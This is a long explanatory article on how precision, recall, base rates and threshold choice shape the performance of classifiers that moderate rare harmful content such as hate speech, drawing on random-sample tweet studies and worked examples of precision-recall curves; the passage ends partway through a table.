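# Precision, recall and threshold choice in classifiers for rare harmful content on social media

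## How a score becomes a moderation decision

Content moderation means checking what people publish on a platform against its rules and removing or restricting what breaks them. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so they use classifiers, programs that learn from examples people have labelled as harmful or harmless. A classifier gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts it ranks as more likely to be harmful. To turn scores into decisions, the platform chooses a threshold, or cut-off, and flags every post that scores at or above it.

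Choosing a threshold is hard because harmful posts are rare, often well under 1% of everything published, so even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags. Changing the threshold to improve one usually worsens the other.

### From text to action

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of tweets sampled at random from a single day on Twitter, gives "Greens are vermin", translated from German, as an example of hate speech with a political target. A hate speech classifier would convert the words of such a tweet into numbers and use them to compute a raw output for each possible label. Many models then apply softmax, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and the number for "hateful" serves as the score.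 Computing a score, say 0.83, does not by itself affect the tweet.

A second piece of software then determines what happens next. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether content is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the content, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), which draws on interviews with platforms and software vendors for the British regulator Ofcom, describes much the same division. The outcome for the tweet that scored 0.83 therefore depends on the platform's thresholds. If the platform removes everything from 0.80 upward, it removes the tweet before any moderator reads it. If removal starts at 0.95 and human review at 0.70, a moderator judges the tweet before the platform takes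 action. If the platform uses a single threshold of 0.90, the tweet stays up.

Platforms arrange these actions differently. Yelp (2024) hides any video that scores above its thresholds and sends it to human moderators, who remove or restore it. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* describes an automated system that checks each upload and publishes it if it finds no violation. The system sends possible violations to moderators, or removes them outright where there is "a high degree of confidence". TikTok can also leave a video up but bar it from the For You feed, its stream of recommendations. Most of the companies in the Ofcom study, according to Winder and colleagues, keep a middle class for "unsure" content, which they send to manual review. This class can be very large. At LinkedIn, Social Media Today reported, the classifier could settle only about 10% of queued content by itself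 at the precision the company requires.

Meta has since begun a phased transition to more advanced AI systems for this work, announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). People will keep the highest-stakes decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. A more capable model may rank posts better, but some rule still has to connect its output to an action.

### The counts behind precision and recall

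Comparing the system's decision on a post with whether the post is actually harmful gives four possible outcomes. A harmful post that the system flags is a true positive (TP). A harmless post that it flags is a false positive (FP). A harmful post that it misses is a false negative (FN). A harmless post that it leaves alone is a true negative (TN), and nearly all posts on a social network are in this group.

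"The truth" here is a human judgement. Tonneau and colleagues trained three annotators for each language or country, gave them detailed guidelines and had them label every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets. That is good agreement, but the tweets they disagreed about still outnumber the hateful ones by about nine to one. Many of those disagreements may not have involved hate.

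The measures are ratios of the four counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that are harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful posts that the system flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that the system flags.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all posts that are harmful. Another name for it is the base rate.

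Prevalence is a fact about the platform and stays the same wherever the threshold sits. The other three change with the threshold.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 are harmful and 997,000 harmless, a prevalence of 0.3%. This is realistic for hate speech, which Tonneau and colleagues found made up 0.7% of tweets on average across their samples. The share was 0.3% for tweets in Indonesian and for tweets from Nigeria, and among the countries it ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, based on content people saw rather than everything posted.

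The platform considers two thresholds for the same classifier. At the loose threshold, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so the system flags 2,400 of the 3,000 harmful posts and 9,970 of the 997,000 harmless ones. Of these 12,370 flagged posts, 19.4% are harmful, which is the precision. At the strict threshold, recall drops to 40% and the false-positive rate to 0.05%, so the system flags 1,200 harmful posts and about 499 harmless ones, for a precision of 71%. The precision and recall at a given threshold are its operating point. The last column of the table shows a classifier that never flags anything.

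| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 2,400 | 1,200 | 0 |
| False positives | 9,970 | 499 | 0 |
| False negatives | 600 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| True negatives | 987,030 | 996,501 | 997,000 |
| Precision | 19.4% | 71% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 98.94% | 99.77% | 99.70% |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds much better than a precision of 19.4%, but here both describe the same 9,970 mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. Companies and journalists do not always distinguish the two. When TikTok introduced automatic video removals in the United States, Axios' *TikTok introducing more automation to video removals* (2021) gave the company's "false positive rate" as 5%. Engadget's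 *TikTok will automate video removals for nudity and violence* explained that one in 20 of the automatically removed videos should have stayed up. That is a share of removals, so it corresponds to a precision of 95%. On the invented platform, a true false-positive rate of 5% would mean 49,850 harmless posts flagged and, at 80% recall, a precision under 5%.

Dividing wrongful removals by everything published makes the errors look smaller still. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the invented platform removed every post above its strict threshold, it would also be below 0.1%, with 499 wrongful removals per million posts, or 0.05%, even though 29% of its removals would be mistakes. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, Meta also estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have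 been wrong, excluding its actions against large spam attacks.

### Why accuracy says almost nothing here

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the system classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). It is the most familiar measure of a classifier, but it is nearly useless for rare harms because true negatives dominate the formula. On the invented platform, 997,000 of the million posts are harmless, so a system that flags nothing is 99.7% accurate. The loose threshold finds 2,400 harmful posts but is less accurate than flagging nothing, and the strict threshold is 0.07 percentage points more accurate. Finding every harmful post instead of none would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

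Accuracy can be misleading when harmful content is rare. Google's machine learning course gives the example of a class that appears 1% of the time, where a model that always predicts its absence scores 99% "despite being useless". In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia built a crude filter from ten keywords associated with toxic language and ran it over about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but removing nothing would have been about 94% accurate. The filter caught 33% of the toxic comments, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic.

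A European Union law obliges platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without saying which measure it means. Wei and colleagues argue that the word should mean precision and recall, partly because plain accuracy can be high even when recall is low. Facebook, for example, reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52, according to figures collected by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

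### Who bears each error

A second argument for keeping precision and recall separate is that the two kinds of error affect different people. Wei and colleagues note that a false positive interferes with the author's freedom of expression, while a false negative leaves up content that may violate other people's right to non-discrimination. A single number that adds the errors together cannot show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

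A user whose post is wrongly removed may also receive a strike against their account. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok removed a video that the British fact-checking organisation had published to encourage critical thinking. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour" after its automated systems identified a violation. It rejected Full Fact's appeal and lifted the strike only after Full Fact had completed a quiz on the rules. As Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out, a platform that acts on more content at the same precision makes more mistakes.

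A missed post harms the people it targets and the people who come across it. There may be many of them, and they are harder to count than people whose posts are wrongly removed, because nobody is notified when a classifier misses a post. TikTok notifies creators when it removes their videos and offers an appeal. People in the EU can challenge either kind of error before an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists disputes over content that platforms removed and over potentially violating content that they left up.

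If a flag only places a post in a queue for human review, a false positive takes up a moderator's time, and the person who posted it may never learn of it. A false positive still affects that person if the platform hides the post until a moderator reviews it, as Yelp does with videos.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. The denominator of recall, TP + FN, is the number of harmful posts that exist, and *Precision-Recall*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, notes that this number does not depend on the threshold. On the invented platform it is always 3,000. A higher threshold removes posts from the flagged set and adds none, so the number of true positives falls or, if every removed post is harmless, stays the same. Similarly, *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* (Buckland and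 Gey, 1994) explains that recall in a document search can only rise or hold steady as the search widens, because "retrieved documents are never unretrieved".

Raising the threshold can either raise or lower precision, because both parts of its fraction change. Precision rises if the posts that drop out contain a smaller share of harmful ones than the full flagged set did. Between the loose and the strict threshold, 10,671 posts drop out, and 1,200 of them, or 11%, are harmful. That is below the 19.4% of the full flagged set, so precision rises to 71%. Those 1,200 harmful posts now go unflagged unless the platform sends posts that score between the two thresholds to human reviewers.

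With a useful classifier, raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, because harmful posts are more concentrated at higher scores but some fall below the new threshold. Buckland and Gey showed that a trade-off between precision and recall is unavoidable if a search is consistently better than random selection. A platform that wants fewer wrongful removals will therefore tend to raise its thresholds, as Meta said it would in January 2025. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promising filters that would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta later reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Higher thresholds would be expected to reduce mistakes, but Meta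 had also stopped scanning proactively for many less severe violations, so they cannot explain the whole drop. The number of mistakes can also fall because a platform removes less content.

Precision can fall as the threshold rises if the highest scores go to posts that aren't harmful. Suppose the invented platform raises its threshold above the strict setting and 100 more posts drop out, 90 of them harmful. It now flags 1,599 posts, of which 1,110 are harmful. Precision has fallen from 70.6% to 69.4%, and recall has fallen too. In samples of real tweets for Arabic, English and Portuguese, and for the United States and Kenya, Tonneau and colleagues found that merely offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among the highest scores. Some neutral tweets also scored high because they mentioned someone else's hate speech, including one that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians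 "subhumans". Raising the threshold removes such a tweet from the flagged set only once the threshold passes the tweet's score, and by then it may have removed many hateful ones.

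## Why precision falls when harmful posts are rare

At the loose threshold, only 19.4% of the posts that the invented platform flags are harmful. If its engineers tested the same classifier at the same threshold on a balanced set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless posts, it would flag 800 of the harmful posts and 10 of the harmless ones, a precision of 98.8%. Recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1% in both settings. Precision differs only because the platform has about 332 harmless posts for every harmful one, while the test set has equal numbers of each.

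### Precision by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for reversing a conditional probability. It can be used to calculate precision, the chance that a flagged post is harmful, from recall, the chance that a harmful post is flagged. The calculation also requires the false-positive rate and the prevalence of harmful posts.

Take one post at random from everything on the platform. The chance that it is harmful and that the system flags it is prevalence times recall, 0.003 × 0.80 = 0.0024. The chance that it is harmless and that the system flags it anyway is the share of harmless posts times the false-positive rate, 0.997 × 0.01 = 0.00997. Together these make up 0.01237 of all posts, so precision is 0.0024 / 0.01237, or 19.4%. In general:

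Precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula and points out that prevalence affects precision but neither of the two rates. Each rate is a share of either the harmful or the harmless posts, so adding harmless posts of the same kind changes neither.

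Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes the formula in terms of the number of harmful posts per harmless one. Rearranged as odds, it splits into a part that depends on the classifier and a part that depends on the platform:

Precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false-positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

The left side is the number of true positives per false positive. Recall divided by the false-positive rate is how many times more likely the system is to flag a harmful post than a harmless one, which is 80 at the loose threshold. A balanced test set has one harmful post for every harmless one, so the system makes 80 correct flags for every wrong one. The platform has 3 harmful posts for every 997 harmless ones, so the ratio falls to 80 × 3/997, which is about 0.24, or roughly one correct flag for every four wrong ones.

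The table applies the formula to both thresholds at several prevalences.

| Prevalence | Harmless posts per harmful post | Precision, loose threshold | Precision, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 89.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 19 | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 44.7% | 89.0% |
| 0.3% | 332 | 19.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 7.4% | 44.5% |

The two thresholds have almost the same precision on the balanced set, 98.8% and 99.9%, but at 0.3% prevalence the strict threshold is more than three times as precise. Williams notes that precision approaches zero as prevalence does, unless the false-positive rate is exactly zero. This means that most of a classifier's flags will be wrong if the harm is rare enough and the classifier makes any false positives.

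A platform that uses one threshold everywhere will get different precision in different places. At the prevalences reported in HateDay, 1.7% for India and 0.2% for Kenya, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both countries would have 58% precision in India and 14% in Kenya.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

The formula also works backwards. To find the false-positive rate that a platform can afford at a given recall and precision, solve for it:

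False-positive rate = recall × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × ((1 − precision) / precision)

With 80% recall and 0.3% prevalence, reaching 90% precision requires a false positive rate of about 0.027%. The system could flag only about 267 of the 997,000 harmless posts, or one in 3,700, compared with 9,970 at the loose threshold. This 37-fold reduction would raise precision on the balanced test set only from 98.8% to 99.97%, a difference that someone reading a table of benchmark results could easily dismiss as noise.

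False positives also distort classifier-based estimates of prevalence. At the loose threshold the system flags 1.24% of all posts, so using the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it fourfold. When a violation is rare, the false-positive rate affects this error far more than recall does. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes a method where a large language model labels sampled posts, breaks the relative error down into its causes. For the loose threshold, false positives add 333% to the true figure, and missed posts subtract only about 21%.

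### Why test sets contain so much harm

Building a test set with the true prevalence of harmful posts is expensive because they are so rare. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 30,000 random tweets by users in Nigeria and found 49 hateful ones, a prevalence of 0.16%. At that rate, collecting 1,000 hateful tweets would have meant labelling more than 600,000 tweets.

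Most dataset builders find posts to label by searching for slurs and other words associated with hate, or by training a preliminary model and selecting the posts it scores highly. According to Tonneau and colleagues, about 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful. At that prevalence, the loose threshold would have a precision of 97%.

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) calls precision computed directly on such a test set misleading, because a deployed classifier will process many more negatives and so make more false positives. Brabec and colleagues, several of whom work on computer security at Cisco, think this mismatch is a common reason classifiers disappoint in industry. They add that inflated results can discourage research on problems that only look solved.

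### Results on random samples of tweets

The Nigerian study was the first to measure the size of this effect for hate speech on a mainstream platform. It used average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall in a single number. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence. Tonneau and colleagues compared three sets of Nigerian tweets: a held-out part of their training data; 2,000 tweets that their models had scored highly, half of them hateful; and the random sample.

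The best models had an average precision of 83% to 90% on the two sets rich in hate, and 34% on the random sample. Models not adapted to Nigeria did far worse. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, fell from 60.2% on the high-scoring tweets to 4.3% on the random sample. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model given only a short instruction, fell from 60.3% to 3.1%. The random sample contained just 49 hateful tweets, so its figures are rough, but the drops are much larger than the margins of error.

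HateDay extended the design to eight languages and four countries. Tonneau and colleagues sampled at random from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, leaving out retweets. They drew 20,000 tweets for each of Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and 20,000 for each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labeled each of the 240,000 tweets, and the researchers kept the majority label.

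The team then ran publicly available models on three kinds of test:

- the random HateDay samples;
- existing academic hate speech datasets, combined by language or country;
- HateCheck, a set of functional tests, which are short examples written to probe known difficulties such as a slur that the speaker is quoting.

The models were the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers for each language or country, Perspective API's score for attacks on identity, and two small language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B). Averaged across all models, average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

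The 9.4% includes some weak models. The best model for each language and country had an average precision on HateDay ranging from 6.5% for Turkish to 42.9% for India, with a mean of about 20%. Even so, no threshold gave the best model both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country. A high score on academic data did not guarantee a high score on HateDay. An open-source classifier for Indonesian scored 90.2% on the academic data and 3.5% on HateDay. The size of the drop varied, and for French, Perspective API fell only from 40.1% to 37.7%.

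In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) later enlarged the dataset to 540,000 tweets from the same day and labelled hate speech using the definition in Twitter's policy at the time. By that definition, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the languages. Perspective API was the best-scoring model in all eight languages, and the table compares its average precision with the earlier results. The two random samples come from the same day, so they are not independent tests, and the change of definition explains some of the difference between their results.

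| Language | Functional tests | HateDay | Enlarged sample, Twitter's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% | 8% |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% | 11% |
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% | 31% |
| German | 96.0% | 18.8% | 12% |
| Indonesian | not tested | 11.1% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% | 21% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% | 28% |
| Turkish | not tested | 6.5% | 2% |

These models rank hateful tweets far above most others. In the enlarged sample, about half of all hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2% for their language. But a threshold that flagged that 3.2% would have a precision of only about 4.5%, because so few tweets are hateful. The same threshold would have a precision of about 94% on a balanced test set.

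Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each tweet. It achieved high recall only at very low precision. A stronger model may well do better, but at 0.29% prevalence it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.03% to reach 80% recall with 90% precision.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, without direct help for users moving to another tool. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new posts with it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying them. The results above also come from particular versions of the model, which Jigsaw retrained from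 time to time without version numbers.

### Posts that are nearly harmful

Rarity explains only part of the gap between benchmarks and real platforms. The formula can convert a test result from one prevalence to another, but Brabec and colleagues derive it by assuming that only the proportions change. Both the harmful and the harmless posts on the platform have to resemble those in the test set. Williams checked the formula on artificial data that met this condition. A curve calculated from a balanced test set closely matched the curve measured on a set with ten times as many negatives as positives. Social media data often don't meet the condition, mainly because real streams contain many posts that look as if they might break a rule but don't.

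Offensive posts are the largest group of such near-misses. An insult or a string of swear words shares much of its vocabulary with hate speech, but it isn't hate speech unless it attacks people for belonging to a group. Offensive tweets also outnumber hateful ones, by a factor of ten in the Nigerian study and by factors ranging from 2.5 (French) to 19 (Portuguese) in HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each HateDay sample were offensive. This share tended to be larger in samples with more offensive tweets per hateful one. In the enlarged sample, 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets were offensive.

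Suppose the invented platform's false-positive rates came from a benchmark whose harmless posts were all ordinary conversation. On the platform, 30,000 of the 997,000 harmless posts are offensive, ten for every harmful one. The classifier flags 25% of these offensive posts at the loose threshold and 5% at the strict one. At the loose threshold it makes 17,170 false positives in total, and precision is 12% instead of the 19.4% the formula gives. At the strict threshold it makes about 1,980, and precision is 38% instead of 71%. The prediction is further off at the strict threshold because few ordinary posts score that high, so offensive posts account for most of the false positives.

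Posts that quote a slur to report or condemn it are another source of false positives. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective API labelled counterspeech (posts that answer hate) as hateful and gave too high a score to slurs that members of the targeted group used about themselves. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Some posts can't be judged without the conversation around them. One example from HateDay is a reply that reads only "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". It may be hateful, depending on what it answers, but the annotators could not tell from the tweet alone, and it scored high enough to count as a false positive. Perspective API scores each text in isolation, so the same words get the same score in every conversation. Platforms can give their own classifiers the thread and the author's history, which may help with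 such cases.

Near-misses also vary by place. In the Nigerian study, a model trained on American data gave very high scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you", because one word in the phrase is spelled like an antisemitic slur. A benchmark of American posts would probably not contain that phrase, so the false-positive rate measured on it would not reflect the error.

Recall on the test set is also an unreliable guide when the harmful posts on a platform differ from those in the test set. Political hate made up as much as 66% of hate speech in the German HateDay sample, and it was more common in most of the samples than in academic datasets. It was also overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best models missed. Across languages and countries, Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where the datasets covered the groups that people actually attack (a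 correlation of 0.76), but they found no significant link between performance and the amount of labelled data.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* reports that when experts reviewed its labelling model's false positives, they rarely found benign posts and typically found material close to the policy line. It concludes that a prevalence estimate inflated by such posts still tracks what users experience as a worse platform. Treating near-misses as small errors is reasonable for a statistic but much less so for removals, where users lose posts that are offensive but permitted, and someone who quotes a slur to condemn it may be punished for objecting to hate.

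### Rescaling a benchmark result

To get a realistic precision figure from a test set with too many harmful posts, evaluators can either discard harmful posts until the proportions match the platform's, or keep every post, measure recall and the false-positive rate, and put them into the formula with the true prevalence. Brabec and colleagues argue for the formula, because discarding scarce examples makes the estimates less reliable. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* favours test data that resemble the real distribution as closely as possible, but also suggests calculating the adjustment when matching the proportions would mean discarding positive examples. Both methods will still overstate precision if the harmless posts in the test set are easier to classify than those on the platform.

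Tuzhykov's (2026) test of Tuteliq Detect, published in *SITO*, illustrates the calculation. Tuteliq Detect is a commercial service that screens messages for harms such as fraud and bullying on platforms with young users. The test set has 2,332 AI-written messages and conversations, about half of them harmful, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Tuzhykov deliberately made the harmless cases hard to classify. Many share the topic and vocabulary of a harmful case, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, and some are harmful messages with the harmful element edited out.

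The table below shows the English results. The last three columns give cautious lower estimates of precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Tuzhykov calculated them with the formula, using the low end of the margin of error for recall and the high end for the false-positive rate.

| Harm | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | At 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
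| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Recruiting money mules | 94.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 98.1% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

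For payment fraud, romance scams and gambling harm, the system flagged no harmless English messages, so precision on the test set was 100%. But each category had fewer than 120 harmless English messages, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate and 1% prevalence, only about one flag in five would be correct. For the three categories with some false positives, the observed rates give a precision of 18% to 36% at 1% prevalence. At the invented platform's 0.3% prevalence, the observed rates for social engineering would give a precision of about 6%.

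Tuzhykov regards these figures as pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because most everyday messages are easier to classify than the test's harmless cases, but as optimistic for a platform where people mostly discuss money, dating or games. Across all languages, the system flagged 5.8% of the harmless cases made by editing a harmful one, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topic, and none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages.

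The machine-written text is a further weakness. Recall was 93.6% on cases written by Claude and 89.5% on those by Gemini, the two models that produced nearly all of the test set. On a small control group written by Qwen, it was 67.9% (19 of 28 harmful cases). Recall might also be lower on text written by real people. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned and paid for the study, although the vendor could correct only factual errors in the manuscript.

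Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure the false-positive rate on a sample of their own traffic, since no ready-made test set can show what precision will be on that traffic. Such a sample contains offensive posts, quotations and half-understood replies in the proportions the classifier will receive.

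## How to draw and read a precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve shows every operating point available to a classifier on a given set of posts. It plots precision and recall as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, usually with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. The best possible point is the top right corner, where the classifier flags every harmful post and nothing else.

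### A curve from ten posts

Drawing a precision-recall curve requires posts that have both a score and a human label. Suppose moderators have labelled ten posts, four of them harmful. You sort the posts by score, set the threshold at the highest score, and lower it one post at a time, recalculating precision and recall at each step.

| Threshold | Newly flagged post | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
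|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 1 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.93 | harmless | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.88 | harmful | 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.81 | harmful | 3 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.74 | harmless | 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.66 | harmless | 3 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.52 | harmful | 4 | 3 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.40 | harmless | 4 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | harmless | 4 | 5 | 44% | 100% |
| 0.08 | harmless | 4 | 6 | 40% | 100% |

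Each harmful post moves the curve right, and also up unless precision is already 100%. Each harmless post moves it straight down. The result looks like the edge of a saw. With thousands of posts the teeth become small, except at the left end, where the system has flagged so few posts that one more can change precision a lot.

Because of the vertical drops, one level of recall can have several precisions. At 75% recall, the ten posts have precisions of 75%, 60% and 50%, depending on the threshold. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) calls this ambiguity a source of confusion when people measure the area under the curve. For a moderator, only the highest precision matters, since the lower thresholds flag more harmless posts and find no more harmful ones.

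Search engine researchers often smooth out the jagged parts of the curve. *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* (2012) gives the usual rule, which is to plot, at each level of recall, the highest precision found at that recall or any higher one. Among the ten posts, this raises precision at 50% recall from 67% to 75%, because a threshold of 0.81 gives higher precision and recall than 0.88. But a smoothed curve can never rise from left to right. If the highest scores go to harmless posts, as they often did with offensive tweets in HateDay, the raw curve starts low and then climbs, and smoothing hides this from someone considering automatic removal.

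At the right end of the curve, the lowest threshold flags everything, so recall is 100% and precision equals the prevalence, which is 40% here. A random ranking would have about that precision at every level of recall, so the baseline for judging a curve is a flat line at the prevalence. On the invented platform, that line is at 0.3%, almost on the axis, and the loose threshold's precision of 19.4% is about 65 times higher. If half the posts in a test set are harmful, the baseline is halfway up the chart.

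Even the worst possible ranking, which puts every harmless post above every harmful one, has some area under its curve. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) derives a formula for the lowest possible precision at each level of recall. By that formula, the area under the worst curve is 31% of the chart when half the posts are harmful and about 0.15% at the invented platform's prevalence. It is therefore unsafe to compare curves by eye if their test sets contain different shares of harmful posts.

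The left end of the curve depends on a convention, because precision is undefined when a system flags nothing. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision recall curve*, the library adds a point with no threshold at 0% recall and 100% precision so that the graph starts on the vertical axis. A curve that starts in the top left corner may therefore begin at a precision that no threshold achieves.

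### Tied scores and the gaps between points

Suppose the classifier had given the posts at 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66 the same score, 0.75. No threshold could then flag one of them without the other two. The curve would jump from 67% precision at 50% recall to 50% precision at 75% recall, and the best operating point in the table, with both measures at 75%, would no longer exist. Software that processes tied posts one by one in file order can still draw that point if the harmful post comes first. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, found this fault in one of the ten tools they examined.

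Tied scores are common when a language model does the scoring. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, asked four vision-language models to rate how abnormal the events in surveillance-style video were, on a scale from 0.0 to 9.0. The models used an average of only 13.5 of the 91 possible scores for 69,634 video segments.

A curve with few distinct scores has wide gaps between its points, and joining them with straight lines exaggerates performance, as Davis and Goadrich (2006) showed in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. Their example has 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. One threshold flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, for 50% precision at 25% recall. A lower one flags 10 positives and 30 negatives, for 25% precision at 50% recall. The lower threshold adds 5 positives and 25 negatives, so each additional positive brings five negatives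 on average. After one more positive, the flagged set has 6 positives and 10 negatives, and precision is 37.5%, while a straight line would put it at 45%. After two more, it is 31.8% instead of 40%. Precision drops fastest at first because the flagged set is still small, so each new group of false positives changes its makeup more.

The gap is larger on the invented platform. Its strict threshold has 71% precision at 40% recall, and its loose threshold has 19.4% precision at 80% recall. At 60% recall, halfway between them, a straight line gives a precision of 45%. Averaging the two thresholds' counts gives 1,800 true positives and about 5,235 false positives, a precision of 25.6%. The platform could achieve this result by tossing a coin to decide whether to flag each post that scores between the two thresholds. A classifier that ranks those posts well would do better, but the platform would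 have to measure a point between the thresholds to confirm that.

Davis and Goadrich's most extreme example is a curve with a single measured point, at 2% recall and 100% precision, on data where under 1% of cases are positive. Joining that point correctly to the right end of the chart gives an area under the curve of 0.031, while joining it with a straight line gives 0.50. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ten tools calculated six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684, for the same classifier, which gave only yes-or-no answers about blood cells.

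Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can inflate the area under it when there are few distinct scores, but this problem almost disappears when there are many. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, measured the area under one simulated curve as 0.354 with steps and 0.353 with straight lines. When they rounded the same scores to seven values, the area was 0.230 with steps and 0.412 with straight lines. Drawing steps, or just the measured points, avoids this inflation. Chen and colleagues also ask researchers to name the tool, its version and its method of joining the points.

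### Putting the thresholds back on the chart

A precision-recall curve has no axis for the threshold, so someone who picks a point at 80% recall cannot tell from the curve which threshold to set in the moderation system. The simplest way to fix this is to label a few points on the curve with their thresholds. Another option is to plot precision and recall as separate lines, with the threshold on the horizontal axis. On that chart, recall falls from left to right and precision usually rises, though the precision line becomes jagged towards the right, where few posts remain above the threshold.

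A chart of precision and recall against the threshold also shows how much harm a small error in setting the threshold would do. The table shows five thresholds that Baygin and colleagues applied to a simulated test set of 2,000 cases, 200 of them positive. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
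| 0.568 | 78.0% | 70.0% | 156 | 67 |
| 0.500 | 82.0% | 60.3% | 164 | 108 |
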